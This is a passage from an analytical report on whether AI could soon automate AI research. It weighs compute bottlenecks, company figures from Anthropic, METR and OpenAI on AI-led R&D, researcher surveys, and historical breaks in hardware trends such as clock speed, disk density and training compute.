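Another way to judge the bottleneck is by the size of the experiments behind past innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation.

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, although some needed a short test on many chips. Among the rest, the compute used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The amount of compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

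Barnett then asked which innovations could have been developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100s, a chip that leading developers use by the thousand. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, partly because researchers facing a cap would use their compute more carefully.

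But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. The MIT team attributed most of the gains to just two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. By Barnett's count, the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, well within the GPT-2 cap, and ran on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10^23 operations, more than 2,000 times as many, and would have far exceeded the cap.

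The inventory also leaves out failed experiments and later work to check that an idea holds up at scale, so the compute that went into these innovations was higher than Barnett's figures. It doesn't cover post-training or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The rising trend doesn't prove that new ideas need larger experiments, since researchers may have used more chips simply because they had them.

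### Whether AI researchers could manage with less

Better researchers might need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that more labour could go into choosing and designing experiments, or into running small ones and extrapolating the results. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many. In their model, however, a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller tests. Scale-dependent innovations make that harder, because they help less in a small test than in a large run.

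Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This is true if researchers can keep testing models of the same ability. But if every test has to be close to the size of the largest training run, experiments would need as much compute as before, because developers would use the efficiency gain to train a better model with the same compute.

Another possibility is that AI researchers would look for different innovations if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run. With compute fixed, progress would stop at that level, however many AI researchers were at work. But past gains may have depended on scale because developers expected to have more compute each year, which gave them a strong incentive to look for methods that suited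 larger runs. Without that growth, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

Barnett also thinks that scarce compute could shift research in this direction. Neither paper shows how many such improvements there are to find. The historical record can't show this either, because leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of compute.

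Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test the bottleneck directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour would cost less than varying the number of staff. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

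## Reports from AI companies and surveys of researchers

AI companies have the best records of how much of their research AI does and how much it speeds that research up, and in 2026 they began to publish some of these records. The figures show AI doing far more of the work than a year earlier. This increase is hard to reconcile with a capability threshold several decades away, unless the research tasks people still do are much harder to automate than the rest. Most of the published figures don't cover those tasks.

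### What Anthropic counts

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

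The company also gives each new model the same test, in which it has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while the code still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs, based on Slack messages and other work records. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, but AI can do most of the task itself. Claude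 led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large portions of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's own reservations that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The percentage also doesn't measure how much each part of the work matters. If Claude led all the routine work while people made the few decisions that determined whether the next model was better, the percentage would be high, but Anthropic would still depend on its researchers.

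An S-curve fitted to the February and August figures would reach 90% in early 2027, but two points are far too few to justify that fit. Even a figure of 100% would not necessarily mean that Claude had reached the capability threshold, because people still have to write the prompts and supervise the work at AL4.

### Why more code does not mean faster progress

Lines of code measure volume rather than productivity. In a post about the 90% figure, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote that much of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

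Even when AI writes valuable code, it speeds up only part of a project. If writing code takes 40% of the time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project runs about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still run only 1.7 times as fast, because the remaining work limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A later company study, covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

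The 52-fold speed-up of training code depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. A large training run that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity could gain at most 2.5-fold from better use of the chips. If the faster code performs the same number of operations, algorithmic efficiency doesn't change.

The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold is still good evidence that the models became more capable, since they all started from the same code. It shows that Claude has become much better than skilled people at improving a program when someone else has defined the goal and the test.

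Staff estimates of their own productivity are closer to the quantity that growth models use. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

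Estimates also differ on how much a given productivity gain speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one Anthropic observed. The post expresses scepticism about this estimate and offers a guess that making all research labour five times faster would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold productivity gain would have nearly doubled the pace of progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies only a small effect.

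### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

In September, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its broader judgement,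 METR put the pace at 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain.

These findings differ less than they seem to. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so the total pace could have roughly doubled without AI having doubled it. METR also had newer models to work with. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September card put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and that adding recent internal models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

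Anthropic's own wording also varied between the public and private versions of its August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version said that AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR reviewed the same report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

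If capability progress doubled in pace, software progress could have sped up even more. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If half of earlier progress came from growing compute, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and that half continued at its old pace, software's contribution would have to rise from 0.5 units of progress to 1.4, a factor of 2.8. Software efficiency that had been doubling every year would now double about every four months. Under the same assumptions, the ends of METR's interval imply that software progress became 2 to 4.6 times as fast.

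If that pace lasted, a capability threshold that was 20 years away at the old rate of growth would be about ten years away. But there are several reasons not to extrapolate METR's result that far. It covers one company over one year. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. And a single new technique can raise the pace for a while. Epoch AI, for example, attributed the earlier acceleration in its measures of capability to reasoning models.

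Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but thought the company had made the right choice. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that the analysis behind this conclusion was redacted.

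In informal polls during the assessment, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Even if METR is right, progress had sped up only about twofold. Such self-reports therefore can't be used to measure the pace of research, and the earlier calibration of 9% per point depends on one.

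METR's result doesn't establish that Anthropic has reached the feedback threshold either. The definition holds compute and staff fixed, but training compute was still growing during the year METR studied. A doubled pace is also consistent with returns to research below 1, in which case the speed-up would fade.

### Agents with a whole research problem

In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The milestone falls short of the capability threshold because people still decide what to research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March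 2028.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little improvement in newer models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discussed below, notes that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

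Anthropic's most impressive example is an AI safety project that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

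Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The difference may be due to scoring. Agents with a numerical target can keep trying until the number rises, whereas anyone writing a paper has to judge whether the work answers the question well. Three projects are too few to confirm this.

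Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual next step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

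These percentages are weak evidence of whether models or researchers have better judgement overall, because Anthropic had selected moments when the human chose badly. On 127 moments when the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In an equal mix of the two kinds of moment, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would win about 42% of comparisons. Nobody knows the right mix, so the test is more useful for comparing models with one another than with researchers.

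### The length of tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with 50% reliability. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic says time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before that.

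METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its test has too few longer tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the difficulty: longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Forecasters therefore lost their most popular measure just as it approached the length of a research project, and they now have to extrapolate beyond it. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026 and counting 2,000 hours to a working year, the horizon in mid-2028 would be:

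| The horizon doubles every | Task length in mid-2028 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 3 working years |
| 4 months | about 8 working months |
| 7 months | about 1 working month |

Even the slowest of these paths reaches month-long tasks within a few years. But METR's tasks are chosen in advance and have clear goals, so the trend doesn't show when AI will be able to decide which month-long project is worth doing.

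### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the clearest account of how researchers disagree. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people, out of 182 invited. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviewers asked how AI would change the pace of AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, and what risks and safeguards they saw.

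Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, although participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They mentioned a shortage of compute in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. The company figures from 2026 fit that expectation so far.

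Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress and tend to hire people who are already optimistic about AI progress. Either explanation could account for the divide, so the divide doesn't show which group is right.

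The figure of 20 out of 25 also does not estimate opinion among AI researchers as a whole, because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. Ten of them came through professional contacts or were recommended as people who might have thought deeply about the subject. None of the core questions asked for a date or a probability. The interviewers defined AI for automating research broadly, as systems that contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Claude arguably meets that definition already, though it has not reached the capability threshold.

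In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel of AI experts when they expected AGI. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a group of forecasters with strong track records.

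That answer doesn't show that the threshold for AI self-improvement is decades away, because the question concerned a different threshold. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could do the work of AI researchers long before it was that good at everything else. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

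*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is at the other end of the range. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think an intelligence explosion could follow, but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

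By one estimate, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers. The central figure is 20 million, because the company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and current models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models, and running that many would take all the compute that OpenAI uses to serve customers.

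Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Using averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they find that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their average for λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work, is 1.40, although λ should be at most 1. If λ were 1 and the returns to research stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The calculation also leaves out shortages of compute and data, which could matter much more.

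The paper's statement that productivity gains are probably approaching the level needed for an intelligence explosion relies on Cunningham and colleagues, who relied on what Anthropic's employees said about their own productivity. The paper doesn't add a new measurement of the feedback. It also isn't a survey, so readers can't tell from its list of authors how common their view is.

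## Hardware and compute trends that broke

Measurements of algorithmic efficiency in deep learning go back only to 2012, so nobody has seen such a trend from start to finish. Computer hardware has longer records, which include exponential trends that engineers understood well but still badly mispredicted when they projected them years ahead.

### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and engineers measure the clock's speed in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps a second. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) reported that the clock speed of Intel's leading processors had risen 50-fold in a decade, a doubling every 21 months. He attributed a factor of about 13 to smaller transistors (the switches that make up a chip) and a factor of about four to better designs.

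In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and predicted that the processors of 2000 would run at more than 0.25 GHz. They ran several times faster. Intel's Gelsinger then predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz.

Other Intel forecasts from those years were lower. In August 2001, Intel executive Paul Otellini demonstrated a laboratory chip running at 3.5 GHz and said the Pentium 4 design should reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*, 2001). About a year later, Gelsinger's forecast for desktop chips in 2010 had fallen to 15 GHz, according to IT World Canada. He said Intel typically kept a design like the Pentium 4 for five to eight years, so Otellini's forecast implied 10 GHz by about 2008.

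Clock speeds instead levelled off just below 4 GHz around 2005. A six-core desktop chip that Intel released in 2010 ran at about 3.3 GHz, between a ninth and a sixth of the speed forecast in 2001. It had about 1.2 billion transistors, so the forecast was right about transistor count.

The clock-speed trend had relied on Dennard scaling, a rule named after the engineer Robert Dennard, by which smaller transistors use proportionally less power. The power a transistor uses is roughly

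P = C × V^2 × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, which fits twice as many transistors into the same area. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistors can switch about 1.4 times as fast. What happens to the heat depends on the voltage.

| Change in one generation | Voltage also falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
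|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Clock speed | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Power per transistor | halves | no change |
| Power per unit of area | no change | doubles |

By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage further without unacceptable leakage, noise and reliability problems, as the think tank CSIS explains in *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*. Leakage is current that flows through a transistor even when switched off. Desktop processors already used 75 to 100 watts in about 2002. Four more generations at a fixed voltage would have made them only about four times faster, but a chip of the same size would have needed 1,200 to 1,600 watts.

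Intel knew about this problem when it made the forecasts. Gelsinger's 2001 paper charted the power that future chips would need if the trends of the previous 30 years continued. It called that power prohibitively large and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz anyway, apparently because he expected engineers to solve the power problem, as they had solved earlier ones. By early 2002, laboratory chips had passed speed limits that designers had perceived only a few years earlier. This was poor evidence that engineers would also pass the next limit, which came about three years later.

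Gelsinger also suggested the alternative that the industry adopted, putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. His colleague Fred Pollack had observed that a new design with twice the area performs only about 1.4 times as well. Two copies of the old design also take up twice the area, but they do nearly twice the work if it can be divided between them. Software that has to do its steps in order gains little from extra cores. The work of training a neural network divides up very well, so AI developers benefited from the switch more than most users did.

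### Hard-disk density

The first disk drive, in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, according to *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006). By 2009, drives stored around 400 billion bits per square inch. That is a 200-million-fold increase, or an average of 43% a year. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a set of slides from the drive maker Seagate, gives a growth rate of 40% a year.

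Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, projected how good hard disks would be by 2020 and compared them with the technologies that might replace them. Later accounts usually give their projection as about 40 terabytes (TB) in a small drive for about $40. This matches growth of 40% a year, which would turn a 1 TB drive in 2009 into a 40 TB drive in 2020.

Seagate's 18 TB drive, one of the largest hard disks on sale in about 2020, had a list price of $561.75, or about $31 per terabyte, according to StorageNewsletter's *SSDs at 30TB and More*. The drive was the larger 3.5-inch size.

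Forecasts from inside the industry also failed. In The Register's *HDD data density to hit 2.4Tb/in² 'by 2014'* (2009), a Hitachi executive predicted that hard drive density would rise sixfold within five years, to 2.4 trillion bits per square inch. AIwire (2014) reported on an industry consortium's new roadmap, which projected growth of 30% a year and said this could bring 10 trillion bits per square inch and 100 TB drives by 2025. Working backwards at that rate gives a density of about 0.56 trillion bits per square inch in 2014, less than a quarter of the Hitachi executive's prediction.

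The 2014 roadmap was also too optimistic. The largest hard disks held 32 TB in October 2024, according to IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60-terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024). Capacity had grown from 18 TB in about four years, or about 15% a year, so the doubling time had lengthened from about two years to nearly five. The roadmap IT Brew describes projects 60 TB by 2028, or about 17% a year, so by 2024 the industry was planning for growth close to the slower rate.

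The physical obstacle is the superparamagnetic limit. A disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetization and erase the data. Anderson's slides projected that the recording method of the time would work up to between 0.5 and 1 trillion bits per square inch, with new methods needed after that. At 40% annual growth from 0.4 trillion, drives would have reached 1 trillion in less than three years. Manufacturers repeatedly postponed the leading new method, which heats each spot on the disk as it is written.

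But the slides also mark an earlier calculated limit, named after the physicist Stanley Charap, as "broken". Disk makers had already passed that supposed physical barrier by changing how they recorded data, so in 2009 an observer could reasonably have argued that they would do so again. They eventually did, but much more slowly than the old trend required.

Meanwhile flash memory, which stores data in chips, overtook disks on capacity. By about 2020 a buyer could get 100 TB of flash in a 3.5-inch case, five years before the 2014 roadmap had forecast that capacity for disks. But neither technology reached the forecast price. A 64 TB flash drive cost $10,900, nearly six times as much per gigabyte as Seagate's disk.

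The disk trend is also a reason to be cautious about Lindy's law. In 2009, the law would have predicted another 53 years of rapid growth in disk density, but the trend had broken by the time of the 2014 roadmap.

### Moore's law

Even the doubling time in Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip, has changed. Gordon Moore originally observed a doubling every 12 months, and in 1975 he predicted that this would lengthen to 24 months in the 1980s. Gelsinger put the doubling time for Intel's leading processors up to 2001 at 1.96 years (about 23.5 months), very close to Moore's forecast.

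That change was large. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a 1,000-fold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. The trend looks unbroken partly because people now state the law with the slower rate. Some still use 18 months, and two OpenAI documents from 2018 use different doubling times, so Moore's law gives a 7-fold gain in one and a 12-fold gain in the other over the same period of about six years.

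The growth came from larger chips as well as smaller transistors. Gelsinger notes that chip area doubled every ten years. In a decade when transistor count doubled five times, one doubling came from larger chips and four from fitting more transistors into the same space.

Predictions that Moore's law would soon end have a poor record. In 2001, when factories cost well over $2 billion each, Gelsinger expected no fundamental obstacle for at least a decade, or before chips with features of 0.03 micrometres. Manufacturers have since gone several generations past that point, but they have slowed down. In 2015 Intel told investors that the time between its chip generations had grown from two years to about two and a half, and its next generation took even longer.

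Most buyers care about cost per transistor rather than transistor count. If a new generation fits twice as many transistors on a silicon wafer but each wafer costs twice as much to make, the cost per transistor stays the same, so buyers have to spend more to get more transistors.

More transistors also do not guarantee proportionally more useful performance. In the decade to 2001, clock speed rose 50-fold, but the speed of the connection between processor and memory rose less than tenfold, and the delay in fetching data hardly changed. A single read from memory went from taking as long as a few instructions to taking as long as hundreds.

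For AI, the relevant measure is how much computing a dollar buys. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, cite estimates that this amount doubled about every 2.3 years from the 1940s on, but only every three to five years in the decade before their paper. They found that Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020 offered just 5% more standard operations per dollar than its chip of 2017. The newer chip could still train models two to three times faster because it stored numbers with fewer digits, but they thought this technique was close to its practical limits.

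Progress then picked up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Extrapolating the stall of 2017 to 2021 would also have produced a wrong forecast.

### Compute for training AI

The trend in training compute reported in 2018 was much faster than any of these. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled only about every two years. OpenAI thought the new trend could well last several more years, though it warned that past trends are not enough to predict how long a trend will continue.

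Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more confident when he addressed a US congressional committee in June 2018. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he wrote "We expect this trend to continue" and added that compute could increase substantially each year for at least five years. Only the second claim, which is much weaker, came true.

Within weeks, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated what the trend would cost. The price of the largest experiment, which Carey put at about $10 million, would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even allowing for cheaper hardware. It would reach $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, and 1% of US economic output in five or six years. Carey allowed up to ten years in case specialised chips made computing far cheaper, and he called Brockman's five-year forecast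 bold.

Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise at the end of 2021, using the prices that Google charged for its AI chips.

| Cost of the largest run if the 2018 trend continued | Comparable expense | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Over $450 million | | end of 2021 |
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
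| $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of today's economy | October 2024 |
| More than total US economic output | | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing makes little difference to these dates. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move from June 2026 to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend in training compute would break within two or three years and might already have broken. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is about 10^20 operations), well below the 20,000 the trend implied.

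Training compute has grown more slowly than the 2018 trend implied. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The largest run it knows of, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the 2018 trend, the largest run would have reached that size around September 2022 and would have been about 900 times larger than Grok 4's by the time Grok 4 came out.

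Part of the difference may come from which systems were measured. OpenAI's trend was based on about 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. A larger set of models from 2012 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. The 3.4-month figure may have been too short even for the years it covered, so compute growth probably slowed by less than the difference between the two headline rates.

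The early growth also started from a very small base. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for less than a week, and most large results up to 2014 used one to eight chips. Researchers could use many times more chips before anyone had to approve a large budget. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to the use of more chips and only part of it to better chips, but a field can go from a few chips to thousands only once.

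Growth since then has depended on spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their hardware cost has doubled every year. At those rates, higher spending supplied three of every four doublings in performance. Quartz (2026) reported Brockman's trial testimony that OpenAI's spending on computing rose from about $30 million in 2017 to a projected $50 billion in 2026. That figure includes running models as well as training them.

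Cost and training time both limit how long compute can keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that rate from the $61 million run of 2023, a single run would cost about $390 billion in 2030. Training runs have also been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

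Chip production also constrains scaling. The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world total only while they hold a minority of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may reach this limit within a few years, and that continued scaling would then require an economic transformation. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which the compute used in training runs has grown.

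### Which causes apply to algorithms

A list of broken trends is useful for identifying what breaks them, and some of those causes apply to algorithmic efficiency. The list can't show how often trends break, because it leaves out the ones that continued.

The physical limits that broke hardware trends mostly have no known counterpart in algorithmic progress. An engineer in 2001 could calculate how much power a 10 GHz chip would need, but nobody can yet calculate the least compute that would train a model of a given ability. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for some algorithms outside machine learning. Without one for AI training, a forecaster has no particular date when the trend should break, but would also get less warning than Intel had. Engineering gains from using chips more fully or storing numbers with fewer digits are exceptions, because they have ceilings that developers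 can foresee.

The 2018 compute trend broke when it required budgets that nobody would pay. Growth models predict a similar break in algorithmic efficiency if each doubling takes more research effort than the last. Slower compute growth could also slow efficiency gains. The MIT team's measurements imply that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows as compute to the power of about 0.42. If compute grows fivefold a year, that effect alone doubles measured efficiency about every 12 months, but if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the doubling takes about 22 months. The exponent comes from small experiments, so these figures illustrate how the two trends could be linked but don't establish the strength of the link.

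Algorithmic efficiency can also stop being a good measure of progress, as clock speed did. After 2005, a forecaster who watched only clock speed would have thought that computing had stalled, even though chips with more cores were doing more work. Efficiency could similarly understate progress if developers improved their models by letting them reason for longer, which does not increase training efficiency. It could overstate progress if catch-up to existing capabilities were fast but progress at the frontier were slow.

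When one hardware trend slows, another source of improvement can replace it, but this helps some forecasts more than others. More cores replaced higher clock speeds, flash replaced some disks, and AI developers made up for slower progress in chips by buying more of them. A projection of effective compute to the capability threshold can still hold after such a change, because it doesn't matter whether the next doubling comes from algorithms, data or hardware. But in self-sustaining acceleration with compute fixed, AI researchers could not buy more chips when one kind of improvement ran out, so they would have to find the replacement in software.

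## How algorithms outside machine learning have improved

Computer scientists were improving algorithms for decades before deep learning, so other fields can show whether steady doubling is normal. Surveys of several fields have found that most algorithms don't improve at a steady exponential rate. Earlier, in 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president claimed that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had, but its evidence came only from software for solving planning problems.

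### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, investigated whether the council's example was typical. They compared the syllabuses of 20 leading universities, picked the 11 areas of computer science that overlapped most, and chose one widely used textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s. The 57 books covered 113 important problems. They call the algorithms that solve one problem a family, and they searched research papers for improvements to each.

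They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got larger. Computer scientists express this growth as a function of the number of items, n, and ignore constant multipliers.

Sorting a list is a simple example. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, takes about n² steps to sort n items. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, takes about n × log2(n) steps.

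| Items in the list | Steps with an n² method | Steps with an n log n method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |

If efficiency doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years to match merge sort's advantage on a list of 1,000 items, and almost 16 years to match its advantage on a list of a million. A company whose lists grew from 1,000 items to a million would therefore see the advantage of merge sort rise 500-fold without any new invention. Scale-dependent innovations in language models also give larger gains as scale increases.

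About half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Improvement in the rest varied enormously and depended on problem size.

| Items | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Doubling time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
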